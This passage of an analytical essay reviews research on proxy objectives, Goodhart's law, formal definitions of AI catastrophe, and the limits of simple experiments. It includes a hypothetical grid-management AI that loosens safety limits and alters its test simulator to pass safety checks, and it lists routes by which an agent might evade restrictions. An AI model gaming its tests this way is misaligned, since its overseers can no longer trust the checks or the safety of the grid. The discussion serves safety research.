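Resource-taking applies to fewer cases, however, because it requires an optimiser powerful enough to outcompete people for something they need. A drug that suppresses irregular heartbeats doesn't take anything from the patient in this sense, but it can still disturb a body that evolution has adjusted to stay alive. A favourable starting point therefore explains that kind of harm better.

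### How much a safe objective has to contain

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* formally models the starting-point explanation by comparing two kinds of ignorance. An uninformed policy contains no information about the environment or what people want. A robot controlled by an untrained neural network will probably fall over and stay there, which is useless but harmless. An agent with an uninformed objective knows its environment very well but pursues a goal unrelated to what people want. A superintelligent robot with a random goal might rearrange the whole world to achieve it.

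In the paper, the contemporary value is the expected result of the best uninformed policy, and the primordial value is the expected result of pursuing the best uninformed objective. The paper considers situations where the contemporary value is much higher, and defines a catastrophe as any result below a chosen threshold between the two.

Suppose an AI maintains the software of an energy grid. If it acts at random, the grid keeps working roughly as it does now, because even getting a change accepted takes considerable skill. But suppose it skilfully minimises the number of outages while passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns triggered when a sensor reading crosses a limit, so the AI loosens the limits and alters the simulator to pass the tests. These changes make a catastrophic blackout much more likely.

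The main theorem gives the least information about people's wishes that a proxy must contain to keep a fully capable agent above the threshold:

information ≥ (1/a) × D(t, b).

Here a is the highest chance a capable agent has of bringing about any single outcome. The threshold is t, and b is the primordial value plus half its standard deviation. D is the KL divergence between a coin that lands heads with probability t and one that lands heads with probability b.

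The factor 1/a arises because the designer has to prepare for many environments. In the paper's simplest case, outcomes fall into 1/a groups and only one group turns out to be possible. The agent finds out which one and picks the outcome in it with the highest proxy score. The designer has to set the scores in advance, so a good outcome must have the highest score in enough of the groups.

The theorem assumes that each outcome's true value is independent of every other's, so learning that one outcome is good reveals nothing about similar ones. It also assumes that what people want is independent of which outcomes the agent can achieve, but people have spent centuries making the outcomes they want easier to achieve.

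How much information the proxy must contain depends heavily on the values assumed. Suppose one outcome in a million is worth 1 and the rest are worth 0, so b is about 0.0005. With a threshold of 0.5, D is about 4.5 bits. If a is one in a billion, the proxy must contain at least 4.5 billion bits, or roughly half a gigabyte. A labeler's choice between two answers provides at most one bit, so a developer who relied only on such choices would need billions of them. But half a gigabyte is not much for a proxy that also draws on human writing.

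The paper suggests a much larger figure, because specifying a single outcome of a coding agent's work might take terabytes and the designer might need millions or billions of outcomes. However, describing an outcome completely is different from finding a good one. By the paper's formula, if one outcome in a million is safe, identifying a safe one takes only about 20 bits. The terabyte figure would be right only if safe outcomes were almost unimaginably rare. That may be true of raw computer data, since random data almost never forms a working program, but it needs a separate argument.

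A second theorem allows some generalisation by sorting outcomes into clusters whose members all have the same true value. The factor 1/a then depends on the chance that at least one outcome in a cluster is possible. The paper argues that clustering may not help, because similar outcomes may be either all possible or all impossible. If they vary independently, though, clustering helps a great deal. With a thousand outcomes in a cluster, each with a one in a thousand chance of being possible, there is a 63% chance that at least one is possible, so the factor falls from 1,000 to about 1.6.

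The paper's last theorem concerns agents with limited capability. The agent starts with an even mix of the policies that look best to someone with no information, and is penalised for moving away from that mix. If some of these policies are actually better than others, a proxy can contain arbitrarily little information and still raise performance above the contemporary value at some penalty strength.

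For example, suppose two policies look equally good beforehand, but one is worth 0.6 and the other 0.4. Choosing at random gives 0.5 on average. A proxy that identifies the better policy 60% of the time contains about 0.03 bits of information, but following it gives 0.52. The theorem shows that a suitable proxy and level of restraint exist, but not that a developer could find them. The main theorem also applies only to a proxy that stays fixed after the agent starts learning about its environment. A designer who keeps correcting the proxy could supply the information gradually.

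### Undoing what people have built

Under heavy-tailed errors, strong selection returns V to the average of the available options. Whether this is a disaster depends on what people had before. It would be one for the people of a city, because the average of all the ways a city's materials could be arranged is rubble.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, make this comparison precise. They were also the authors of the theorems on information. They define two reference points:

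- Baseline value is what people can expect if nobody deploys the AI. It includes both the present state of the world and the improvements people would go on to make.
- Orthogonal value is the expected value of a course of events that is independent of what people want. To fix a single figure, they take the distribution of such events with the shortest description as a computer program.

Performance is catastrophic to degree η if it is no higher than

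η × orthogonal value + (1 − η) × baseline value.

At η = 0, this includes anything no better than the baseline. At η = 1, the AI has cancelled the baseline's entire advantage over an unrelated course of events.

They calculate the baseline and orthogonal values for a board 48 squares wide. One random square is the most desirable and another is the least desirable. The world starts fairly close to the desirable square, and at each step people have an 80% chance of moving it one square closer. The baseline value is about 7.8, of which 4.1 comes from the good starting position and 3.7 from later improvements. The orthogonal value is 0, because events unrelated to people's wishes are as likely to leave the world near the bad square as near the good one. A result of 3.9 or less would therefore be catastrophic to degree 0.5.

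Marklund and colleagues give a more intuitive example using Minecraft, a computer game in which players build with blocks. They imagine a world with a billion cells, each of which can hold any of 440 kinds of block, where someone has spent a long time building a city. A very short program can fill the world with random blocks or with nothing but air, but a program that describes beautiful parks and buildings must be longer, so the simplest courses of events contain no city.

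They are also very unlikely to contain anything the builder would hate, such as a city of giant spiders. So orthogonal value is far below the baseline but well above the worst an AI could do on purpose. Marklund and colleagues compare this to people cutting down a rainforest, which is a catastrophe for the animals but much better for them than deliberate torture.

This answers the complaint about the average. A return to orthogonal value is a disaster when people start far above it, even if V never becomes unusually low compared with all possible worlds. But the definition doesn't show that pursuing a proxy will cause such a return. Marklund and colleagues first tried to define this reference point, much like the primordial value, as the value that a highly capable agent with an unrelated goal would achieve. They now call that approach "problematic" because it relies on non-obvious facts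 about the environment. The same doubt applies to the gap between contemporary and primordial value in the earlier theorem.

The baseline is also stricter than the starting point used to define a net loss. On the 48-square board, an AI that froze the world in its starting position would achieve 4.1. Nothing would get worse, but the outcome counts as catastrophic to degree 0.47 because people would lose their future improvements. The person who wanted to see more red would suffer the same kind of loss.

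The explanation depends on people starting from a good position, and Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that the gap can reverse. If the world began near the worst square and people's efforts kept making it worse, an unrelated course of events would be an improvement. They call this case contrived, which is fair for the world as a whole but less so for particular institutions. A badly run school, for example, may have little to lose from a new way of working.

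Neth's condition of Actual Balance is a similar assumption about a single neglected feature. It holds that people have some of the feature now and would be worse off without any. The simulations also fit the explanation, since losses were more common in Laidlaw and colleagues' study, where the agents had sensible behaviour to abandon, than in Karwowski and colleagues', where the agents had none. But this is weak support, because the two studies chose their cases differently and counted different kinds of loss.

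### Which failures get a name

One reply to *The reverse Goodhart problem* held that Armstrong's asymmetry was simply an observation. Goodhart had seen proxies diverge for the worse in many fields and never for the better, and stated this as a law. According to this commenter, nobody has since found a counterexample outside the law's accepted exceptions. These include proxies that are close enough to the goal, such as the statistics baseball teams use to choose players, and proxies that people have little reason to manipulate, such as age as a condition for a discount.

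Goodhart was talking about monetary relationships that broke down, and his wording didn't specify a direction. The exceptions to Goodhart's law make it hard to refute. If a proxy works well under pressure, a defender of the law can say the proxy must have been close enough to the goal, but nobody would have known this before trying it.

A respondent in the same discussion argued that so many examples could hardly point the same way without some mechanism causing it. That is true, but the mechanism could be how people collect the examples. Suppose 500 proxies diverge for the worse and 500 for the better. If people write about 20% of the harmful cases and 1% of the beneficial ones, there will be 100 published failures and 5 published successes.

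If people had reported both kinds equally often, the chance that 20 examples chosen at random were all harmful would be about one in a million. With this difference in reporting, it is about 38%. A set of examples that are all harmful is therefore weak evidence about proxies in general unless we know how people found them.

Favourable divergences are probably reported less often than failures, because failures like the shoe factory's make better stories and successes are harder to notice. A school whose pupils learned more than their test scores suggested may never find out, since people rarely look for a second measure of V when everyone is satisfied. Even if they find a favourable gap, they are likely to call the proxy cautious or the policy a success rather than describe it as a general phenomenon. One commenter on Armstrong's post agreed that a favourable divergence was possible but struggled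 to think of a real example.

Selective noticing can also hide harm. If nobody measures V, a slow or delayed fall in it may go unrecorded while the proxy's rise looks like success. Organisations also tend to abandon the proxies that fail most obviously, so a survey of proxies still in use would miss those failures. So we can't correct for selective noticing by assuming that the missing cases are all good ones.

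An unselected sample might include every drug that a regulator approved over ten years based on a surrogate endpoint, or every bonus scheme that a group of school districts introduced. Researchers would predict in advance how much V should rise with U in each case and publish every result, including those where U and V did not diverge.

Even a small sample of this kind could be informative. If harmful and beneficial divergences were equally common, a sample of 20 divergences would have about a 2% chance of including at least 15 harmful ones. If 80% were harmful, researchers would expect about 16.

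Karwowski and colleagues' simulations come close to this design, but they sampled random rewards rather than human proxies. Selective noticing can't explain the decline in the gold-model experiments, because researchers measured V at every level of pressure and reported the early gains as well as the later fall. Selective noticing is mainly relevant to the claim that such declines are nearly universal.

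### What simple experiments can reveal

A perfect sample of today's proxies would still leave out extreme optimisation, because nobody has yet pursued a proxy that hard. Simple models might fill the gap, but Kovarik and colleagues doubt that they can do so for the most serious risk. They compare the problem to a dispute over whether a rocket will miss the moon because the moon moves. A model in which the moon stays still can't settle the dispute, however accurate it is in other ways. They look for features that a model must have in the same sense if it is to test the argument for extinction:

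- The things people care about can't be basic labels in the model. If an agent has one action called "help" and another called "harm", the model can't show how hard it is to specify help.
- The agent must be able to alter or dismantle almost any part of its surroundings.
- Some outcome must represent human extinction.
- There must be a way around restrictions, such as other agents to influence, the ability to make copies, restrictions that are physically part of the world, or processes unknown to the designer.

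A model of the Earth inside Minecraft would have the first three features but not the fourth. The boards and random worlds in Karwowski and colleagues' simulations lack most of the four features, because rewards are attached directly to states and agents have only a few fixed actions. So how often V declined in those worlds is not evidence for or against extinction.

The model should also be a serious attempt to represent reality, and experts must be able to work out the near-optimal strategy for each goal in order to prove anything with it. This last requirement conflicts with the others, which each make the model more complicated. The real world has every feature on the list, but nobody can solve it mathematically, and testing the argument there might require building the dangerous system. Kovarik and colleagues conclude that current scientific methods might be unable to detect the risk,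 if it exists.

Kovarik and colleagues don't prove that a suitable model would be too complex to analyse, and their conclusion doesn't support either side of the debate about extinction. It does mean that the absence of disasters in small experiments is weak reassurance about very powerful AI. They also suggest splitting the question into parts that simpler models can handle. One such part is the effect of the starting position. Researchers could give simulated agents the same proxy and the same true value, start some from good behaviour and others from poor behaviour, and compare how often each group ends up worse off.
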